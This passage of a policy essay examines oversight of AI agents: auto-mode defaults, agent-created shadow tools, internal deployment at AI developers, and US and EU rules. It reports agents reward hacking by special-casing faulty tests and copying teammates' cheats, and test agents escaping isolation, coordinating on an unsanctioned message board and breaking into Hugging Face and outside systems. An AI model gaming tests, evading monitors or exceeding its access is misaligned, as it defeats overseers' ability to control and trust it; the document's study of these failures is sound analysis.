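Whether the change is sensible depends on how well the other forms of supervision work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested one of them, the review of finished work. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. They required everyone to run basic checks before handing in the code and warned them that passing didn't guarantee the code was correct. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect.

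Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. When they failed to fix a defect and rated their confidence in the code, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often not the kind that could expose the problem. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Across the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 and recognized what it meant in 30.

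These results weaken Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users have better instincts about when to step in. In this study, people who often used agents were no better at fixing the defects than people who rarely used them. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people.

The study offers some support for Rasmussen's model, which predicts that people adjust their checking to the errors they hear about. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may also have helped. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence,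 though it does justify a larger study.

Several participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said they checked less because the stakes were low. This is a reasonable way to save effort, and the researchers don't conclude that people should check everything. But the participants couldn't tell when a light check was inadequate. The overall rate at which people fixed defects might be quite different in ordinary work, because the tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and the share fixed varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

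There is therefore a stronger case for dropping routine permission prompts than for trusting what replaces them. Few people seem to read the prompts after the first fifty, and an automated check probably does better. But auto mode checks for dangerous actions, not wrong answers. In the version that Anthropic's engineers described, Claude could edit files inside the project without the classifier checking the change. A billing program that ignores refunds would get through, and a person who knew what to test would still have to catch it.

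### Who could review the new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (Pro, Max and Team) (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Users who had not chosen a setting received a notice in the product. Any setting a team's administrator had already fixed stayed in place. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers, and for those who reach Claude through its programming interface or another company's cloud service, to give administrators time to review it.

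Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month, but in late November its announcement still described the mode as optional for them. Ganglani (2026) wrote in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* on 23 November that auto mode had become the default on every Claude Code plan, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't confirm this. In an update of 22 October, Anthropic extended the default to most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans and promised to email Enterprise administrators before their default changed.

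This is close to the comparison needed to test the strong claim about entry routes, because one vendor made one change to one product. The entry route determined who got a chance to review the change. An employee on an Enterprise contract kept the old default while an administrator considered the new one. An employee doing the same work on a personal Pro account saw an on-screen notice, but the employer had no contract for that account and so had no reason to hear about the change.

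Administrators who had the chance to review the change didn't necessarily do so. Some clearly made a choice, such as those at Garner Health, who turned auto mode on for all 550 employees. Others may ignore the email. Stakes could also explain part of the difference, since large customers have more to lose from a surprise and Anthropic has more to lose by upsetting them. And if auto mode is as good as Anthropic's tests suggest, the accounts where nobody reviewed the change got the safer setting first. A missed review is a failure of oversight even when it causes no harm.

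### How agents bring in tools that nobody registered

An agent can also bring other software into an organization. Suppose an analyst asks an approved agent to email a sales summary every Monday. The agent might install a software package, write a script, give it access to the sales database and schedule it to run each week. The purchase review covered the agent but not the script, which didn't exist yet. The script might keep running after the analyst has moved to another job, much as the former physician's transcriber kept joining a hospital's meetings.

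Canale and Soulis call such leftovers "second-order" shadow IT. They emphasize that the agent works with its user's privileges, so it can usually install or connect to anything the user could. They cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developers' set-ups, in which about half the developers had at least one outside server that gives agents extra tools. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory.

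The permission prompt may be the only checkpoint on this route, and it is a weak one if the user approves 97% of prompts. Automated checks could be stronger than user approval. Anthropic's account of auto mode describes default rules that block an agent from leaving scheduled jobs behind or running code from unfamiliar sources, unless the user has authorized it. But the vendor writes those rules, and a user's authorization doesn't add the script to the employer's list of software.

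A simplified version of Canale and Soulis's growth model, in which some of these tools create others, is:

*next month's tools = this month's tools × (1 + creation rate − retirement rate) + tools that people add*

The creation rate is the number of new tools that an average existing tool makes in a month without anyone asking. If a fifth of the tools each make one new tool every two months, the rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The retirement rate is the share of tools that the organization removes or people abandon.

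Take a company with 100 employees who all use unapproved agents, and suppose that each adds one tool every two months with an agent's help. That makes 50 new tools a month before any tool has created another. Starting from zero, with a creation rate of 10%, the total depends heavily on retirement:

| After | Retirement rate of 5% | Retirement rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 800 tools | 460 tools |
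| 2 years | 2,230 | 710 |
| 3 years | 4,790 | 840 |
| 5 years | 17,680 | 950 |

Growth keeps speeding up in the first case, while in the second the total levels off at 50 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 1,000, or ten tools per employee. Canale and Soulis also get ten tools per employee from their own illustrative figures, ten times the level in their version without agents. Retiring tools faster can stop runaway growth, but to bring the total back to its old level, employers also have to limit how many tools people and agents create, for instance by offering approved alternatives.

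These rates are also invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of the most important one, how often agent-made tools create other tools without a person's involvement. If the true rate is close to zero, agents will add many tools but the total will level off. Factors the model leaves out, such as computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating, would also limit real growth.

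An organization has to find a tool before it can deliberately retire it, and Canale and Soulis built a detector for this purpose. Behaviour alone didn't identify agents well, because ordinary automation connects to the internet and runs commands in much the same way. Adding evidence that the program was contacting an AI service worked better. In a small trial on one computer, with agents built for the purpose, the detector found each agent in most runs and didn't mistake ordinary programs for agents. It was less reliable with agents that ran only briefly or occasionally.

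When the detector finds an agent, it shows the employee the company's AI policy and prompts them to acknowledge it, without blocking anything. This checkpoint applies regardless of how the agent arrived, but it comes after use has begun, so it can't provide an evaluation beforehand.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output, so one agent's behaviour can influence the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

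Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. For example, if a test expected 2 + 2 to equal 5, a cheating agent would write code that adds correctly except when given 2 and 2. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

Other agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automated system labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.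 Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents who saw it from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated. Adding a note to an accepted cheat that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it.

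Nearly all of these results come from one OpenAI model, which accounted for about 80% of the agents. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely than an OpenAI model to copy cheats, so the ranking may depend on the task.

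The gap between 7% and 94% is the important result for anyone who evaluates agents before use. A company could test an agent alone, find that it rarely cheats, and then put it in a team where it nearly always does. A realistic local evaluation would have to include the other agents' work and the labels the company's own system gives that work.

### How far this resembles normalization of deviance

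At NASA, a process that was supposed to catch problems such as O-ring damage formally accepted the damage instead, and each acceptance made the next one easier. Acceptance had a similar effect in Vaid's experiments, where a process also approved what it was supposed to catch. Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat if the record labelled it accepted, and in their written reasoning they often cited the acceptance as grounds for copying. Such reasoning can leave out what drives a model's behaviour, so the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence.

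The resemblance is weaker in other respects. NASA's engineers stayed within the rules as they loosened their standard, whereas Vaid's agents broke a written rule they had been given, often after seeing a single example. The agents' behaviour is closer to the popular version of Vaughan's theory. Vaid compares it with research on social norms, which finds that people are more likely to break a rule when they see that others have broken it.

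Agents may also have copied cheats because the cheats worked. Honest code could never pass the faulty test, and a teammate's cheat showed them how to pass it. This would explain why many agents copied cheats that were labelled as rejected in the record. NASA's engineers, by contrast, already knew how to launch a shuttle with damaged seals, but needed a reason to believe that it was safe.

The biggest difference is how long the effect lasted. NASA's looser standard survived changes of staff because newcomers inherited the charts and precedents that contained it. Vaid's agents carried the habit over to new problems within a single conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%.

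Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one agent that cheated in every round, and each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The agents had learned a trick for one task but had not developed a lasting change of standard like NASA's. Vaid leaves open whether such a change would form if agents kept a permanent shared memory of accepted work.

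## AI developers' use of their own models

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, predicted in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced models would exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. A developer that keeps its best model to itself can use it to do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce, while competitors and regulators learn little about it. Apollo mainly feared that a model with aims its developers did not intend could influence the design of later models, and that a company could gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed.

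Internal deployment is the extreme case of in-house development. Duke's sepsis team faced many checkpoints because other departments controlled the data and staff it needed. An AI developer already has the model, computers and staff, so employees can start using a new model as soon as the company gives them access.

### Which checks wait for a public release

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. It may let outsiders test the model first, and it adds filters against misuse. Customers and journalists then find faults that the developer missed.

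Many AI developers' safety policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, focused on testing models before release. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this approach does not suit AI, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Testing before release does suit cars and toys, because they mainly endanger the people who buy them.

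Even the outside tests that come with a release can be brief. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the tasks alone. METR concluded that the model was a roughly normal step forward, based partly on information from Anthropic.

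All three developers now have some checks that apply before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review process for models before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the safety reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

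| Developer | Research and internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Review before internal deployment, automated monitoring of use, and software that blocks some actions | System card, filters against misuse and some outside testing |
| OpenAI | Isolated research environments, tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring | System card and protections against misuse and unintended behaviour at scale |
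| Google DeepMind | Safety review of large internal deployments, for models that could greatly speed up AI research | Safety review for models that reach one of the framework's danger thresholds |

Some of these checks can stop an action, while others only detect it afterwards. Part of Anthropic's internal monitoring is "asynchronous", meaning that software examines the records after the model has acted. OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

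A check can also depend on what a model can do. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI saw early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted researchers' work on Astra to more secure environments before it had finished assessing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

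It did not reduce the amount of research for long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for trial-and-error training and experiments fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving to other models. City employees do much the same when they use a purchasing card to avoid a slow tender. The substitution was harmless if the other models were less dangerous, but a developer has to check that they are.

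### How much work OpenAI's agents do

A second OpenAI report with the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 18 November and shows how much internal use there is to oversee. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes its main figures. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents completed, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may be due to researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate, rather than to better models.

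Agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who did nothing but watch would have to follow almost six agents at once. Some of those hours need little attention, such as when an agent is waiting for an experiment to finish. Even so, people can't supervise this much activity closely, so most of the monitoring has to be automated. Permission prompts would not help much if researchers approved them as readily as other users do.

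Researchers did step in on harder tasks. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But a researcher who steps in to rescue an experiment is looking for whatever is blocking it, and may not be looking for unsafe behaviour.

Agents' work inside a company can also affect the public later. OpenAI's researchers said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Tests at release examine the finished model and might not reveal a flaw in the work that led to it.

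### Safeguards that did not cover internal work

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* reports that when developers use their own models internally, they configure them differently than for public use, give them more access and use them for higher-stakes work. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons show how much the difference in configuration can matter.

Anthropic first released models with bioweapon filters in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

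Whether this safeguard applied depended on how a person reached the model, as the strong claim about entry routes would predict. A lack of resources can't explain the difference, because the filters already existed. Lower stakes could explain it if Anthropic had good reason to think the contractors were much less dangerous than customers. Developers' need for some unfiltered answers to train and test models is a weak reason to exempt every conversation on a platform for eleven months.

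Anthropic's August report also disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the case among Anthropic's admissions. Even an AI company with elaborate monitoring can have agents that the monitoring doesn't cover, so it matters there too whether a reviewer sees a system at all.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the tests could show the full danger. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

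METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

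OpenAI had set up the test, so this was not a hidden tool like the Ontario physician's transcriber. The agents still cooperated for days, so any monitoring of the test failed to stop them in time. Evaluating a model also involves using it, and this evaluation ran with some of the usual protections removed. Developers may neglect to oversee their tests if they think of them only as a way to check their models.

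On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training. It also paused trial-and-error training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training runs in mid-2026, but has since extended monitoring to them.

Two of the rival explanations, scarce resources and low stakes, fit the incident poorly, because OpenAI had the experts to watch the test and the test's subject made the stakes obvious. But the incident doesn't show that the internal route was the cause, since OpenAI might have watched a released model no more closely in the same test. The investigation was also short, with three people spending a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to redact their findings, but they wrote that it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions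 except where their report noted it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem at the company. On four occasions, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. Here too, the models ran without the safeguards used in released versions.

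Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which dated from January. Staff noticed that set only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious. The record of the January incident had existed for about seven months, but it did not contribute to oversight until an outside review gave someone a reason to look.

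### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* in high-stakes settings as "low" as of 15 July 2026, up from "very low" in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company's most capable model at the time, which it called Model 2, was in its view slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic used Model 2 internally and had no plans to release it, so a report limited to released models would have left it out.

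In the report, Anthropic also argues for looking inside the company, because it judges that internal use is more likely than outside use to lead to a catastrophe through the kinds of misalignment it considers most plausible. If checks began only at release, the more dangerous use would be reviewed later.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the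 public evidence suggested.

Models' limited abilities offer poor long-term reassurance, because developers are working to improve them. If a model becomes more capable while the safeguards stay the same, METR's main reason for calling the risk low becomes weaker, even if nothing has gone wrong with the company's procedures.

METR based this review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR said its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. METR used much more nonpublic data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different danger, the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's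 early warning threshold.

Readers can check little of the reasoning behind this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that the outsiders who most need the evidence have to trust METR's reading of it.

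METR's access has since improved. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬, 2026, 日本時事新聞). A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement could not work because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives them.

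The last objection is the most serious. METR can inspect and publish, but only Anthropic can switch a model off. Outside inspection still has some value without that power, as the discovery of the January incident shows.

Google is harder to assess. It took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined risks from agents used inside the four companies. Most of the evidence about internal use at all four comes from documents they wrote or outside work they permitted. Their admissions of failure are fairly credible, since a company has little to gain by inventing them. But a company that reports few failures may have good oversight or may not have looked for failures.

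### Keeping the strongest models internal

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described them to Axios reporter Madison Mills. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether.

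Withholding a model limits some kinds of harm. Criminals can't use it to hack a hospital unless they steal it, and the developer knows who its users are. If the model misbehaves, the company can shut it down without cutting off millions of customers. Some people also hope developers could share much of the benefit through narrower products for science, mathematics and business, while keeping the full model to themselves.

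However, outsiders would then be least able to see what the model does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that public scrutiny often leads companies to fix problems once they become visible, and that internal use gets no such scrutiny. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety. Executives could do this without releasing a model, by using an unsafe one internally to get ahead of competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

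The two arguments mostly concern different dangers. Withholding a model protects well against misuse by outsiders but poorly against a model that evades its developer's control, because an internal model may have access to the company's code and to the training of its successors. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need a public release to do it. Before its staff start relying on a model withheld for safety reasons, a company therefore has good reason to apply the tests and outside reviews that would have come with a release.

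### Laws that reach internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses developers' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around their oversight. It must also explain how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.

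These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the state may learn about a risk that the public doesn't. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, which leaves out many serious failures. The law doesn't require outside testing or government approval before internal use. Developers must publish a report on each new model only when they make it available to others.

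The EU's AI Act addresses internal use less directly. Its duties for general-purpose models apply mainly once a company places a model on the EU market. According to the Act's introductory text, a model used only for internal processes doesn't count as placed on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a research model meets this description, but a regulator could reply that a model that does much of the work on a commercial product is essential to it.

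Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office is due when the model goes on the market, so a model like Anthropic's Model 2 might never need one of its own.

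In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers of the most advanced models should have to document safety earlier, before continuing any trial-and-error training run. The documents would ideally resemble the *safety cases* used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI calls this standard aspirational and is still working on a framework for it.

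## Which routes laws and workplace controls reach

California's SB 53 concerns a handful of companies that train the largest models. Most organizations only buy or use AI, and the rules they face start to apply at different points. Purchasing rules don't cover free accounts. A rule about uses can cover every entry route in principle, but it works only if someone notices the use. Some rules apply once a system falls into a risk category, and some require a new review after the system changes. US federal agencies follow separate rules for buying and using AI, which makes the two approaches easy to compare.

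### US federal rules for buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. One of them, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), covers AI that agencies acquire. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts once an agency renews or extends them.

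The purchasing memorandum requires an agency to convene a team from different departments, test the products on offer as far as practicable, and secure the right to monitor the system it chooses. Any independent evaluation has to use the agency's own data. That data should resemble what the system will handle in practice, and the vendor should not be able to see it.

Embedded AI features face much lighter requirements. OMB exempts AI inside a "common commercial product" if the product is widely available to the public and has substantial uses other than AI. This exempts a word processor that suggests text, but probably not one that people use mainly for its AI. AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative is also exempt. When a vendor adds AI to a product already under contract, the agency can count on advance warning only if the contract requires it. OMB tells agencies only to consider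 asking for such a clause.

One check in the memorandum applies beyond tenders. Before an agency runs AI as part of its information systems, a responsible official must grant an *authorization to operate*, which accepts the system's security risks. Agencies need this authorization for software they build as well as software they buy. Because it is a security check, a system can pass it and still give wrong answers.

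### US federal rules for using AI

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers AI systems that agencies develop, use or acquire, whatever their cost or supplier. The strictest requirements apply only to *high-impact* uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or access to credit. OMB presumes certain uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, screening job applicants and detecting fraud against government services. An official who thinks a system doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing.

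Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let people appeal its effects. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the AI.

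The use memorandum also calls for reassessment after a "significant modification", meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A new purpose can count as one even if the software stays the same. Under such a rule, the Chinese firm that turned a sales aid into a surveillance tool would have had to reevaluate it.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. This makes sense, since an agency often needs a pilot to find out whether a system works. But OMB sets no maximum length for pilots, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses whose stage was known were in a pilot or not yet deployed. The chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements, though few agencies have used this power.

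### What counts as high-impact

Managers who classify a system as high-impact take on testing, paperwork and monitoring, so they have a reason to avoid that label. The Department of Energy listed Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one of its laboratories as high-impact before the April deadline but not afterwards, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Environmental Protection Agency made the same change for a records management system. Either change could be correct, since an office assistant, for example, is rarely used to make decisions. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, which also removed them from the requirements.

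A memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, could remove many more systems from the high-impact category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that AI for evaluating job applicants usually isn't high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the decision is based on that review. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates can strongly influence hiring without being subject to the safeguards.

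OPM's position has some support in OMB's text, which accepts that AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. But OMB also states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. The weakness of OPM's position is practical, because it exempts a system from testing on the assumption that officials will independently review the system's output. People in other settings, including two federal judges' chambers, have failed to do this. An agency that relies on the exemption should at least measure how often its officials disagree with the AI.

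### What the federal inventories leave out

Agencies have to list their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers pilots and AI embedded in other software, which closes part of the gap in the purchasing rules. For twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings and drafting documents, an agency can report once for all its offices. This saves a lot of work, but the entry doesn't show which offices use which product. Agencies have to give details of testing and monitoring only for deployed high-impact uses.

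In the 2025 inventories, Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, of which 445 were high-impact. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk information. A single blank field was enough to put a use in that group, and agencies first published these inventories before the April deadline, so they had not necessarily neglected those systems. Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses, according to GovExec (2026). By late April it had filled in all nine risk fields for the 90 then in operation. At least five other departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had posted no update when FedScoop checked.

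Other systems were missing from the lists or appeared on them late. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. The inventory left out several AI tools that, according to officials, the IRS had obtained under contract to help build criminal cases. Eleven uses took a year or more to appear. One of them, which looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, began in November 2022 but was not listed until June 2025. Officials attributed some of the delays to changing definitions of AI and the time it took to tell staff about the inventory requirement.

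GAO found in a separate review that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had paused AI use except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, which should have made its AI easy to count. In January 2026 the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found the pilot missing from the inventory and considered it high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the software could flag loans as fraudulent and OMB lists fraud detection as a presumed high-impact use. In July the agency announced that it was deploying the software and formalizing the pilot (SBA, 2026), which would make it hard for the agency to rely on the exemption for pilots.

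Both agencies had contracts for the missing tools, so someone in purchasing knew about them. But a formal purchase did not ensure that the people who kept the AI inventory heard about it, which counts against the strong claim about entry routes. However, auditors can find a contracted tool much more easily than an employee's free account, so these audits can't show which route leaves more AI undetected.

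### Risk categories in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A vendor that supplies a system for free, such as in a trial, is still a provider, and so is an organization that builds a system for its own use.

Most of these duties depend on whether the system is *high-risk*. That category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and complete a conformity assessment before supplying it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee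 the system, monitor it and keep the logs the deployer controls for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers before using such a system at work. Public bodies and some companies, including those that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030. The Act's bans on certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, have applied since February 2025.

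A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could take on a provider's duties, even if it wrote no software and paid nothing.

The Act has no specific rule for an employee's unapproved use. It defines a deployer as a person or body using AI "under its authority" and excludes only personal, non-professional activity. That exclusion doesn't cover a recruiter who ranks job applicants with a private chatbot account, but it is less clear whether the deployer is the recruiter or the employer. The employer could argue that it never authorized the use, and a regulator could reply that the recruiter was doing the employer's work. Either way, the employer can't assign someone to oversee a system it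 doesn't know about.

### A US rule for clinical software

In US medicine, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software depends largely on whether the software is a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has excluded from that category some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and a professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations without relying primarily on them. Software that meets these conditions needs no FDA clearance, whether a hospital buys it, receives it in an update or gets it for free.

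The FDA can change whether it treats software as a medical device even if the software stays the same. Duke's staff relied on draft guidance when they decided that Sepsis Watch was not a device, but the FDA's final guidance in 2022 listed software that alerts clinicians to sepsis as an example of a device. The FDA relaxed the guidance in January 2026, including for some software that offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. A rule based on the type of software applies to every route, but a hospital that assumes software doesn't need testing if it isn't a device may not check it at all. Software cleared by the FDA would still need local evaluation.

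### Do bans and approved tools reduce unapproved use?

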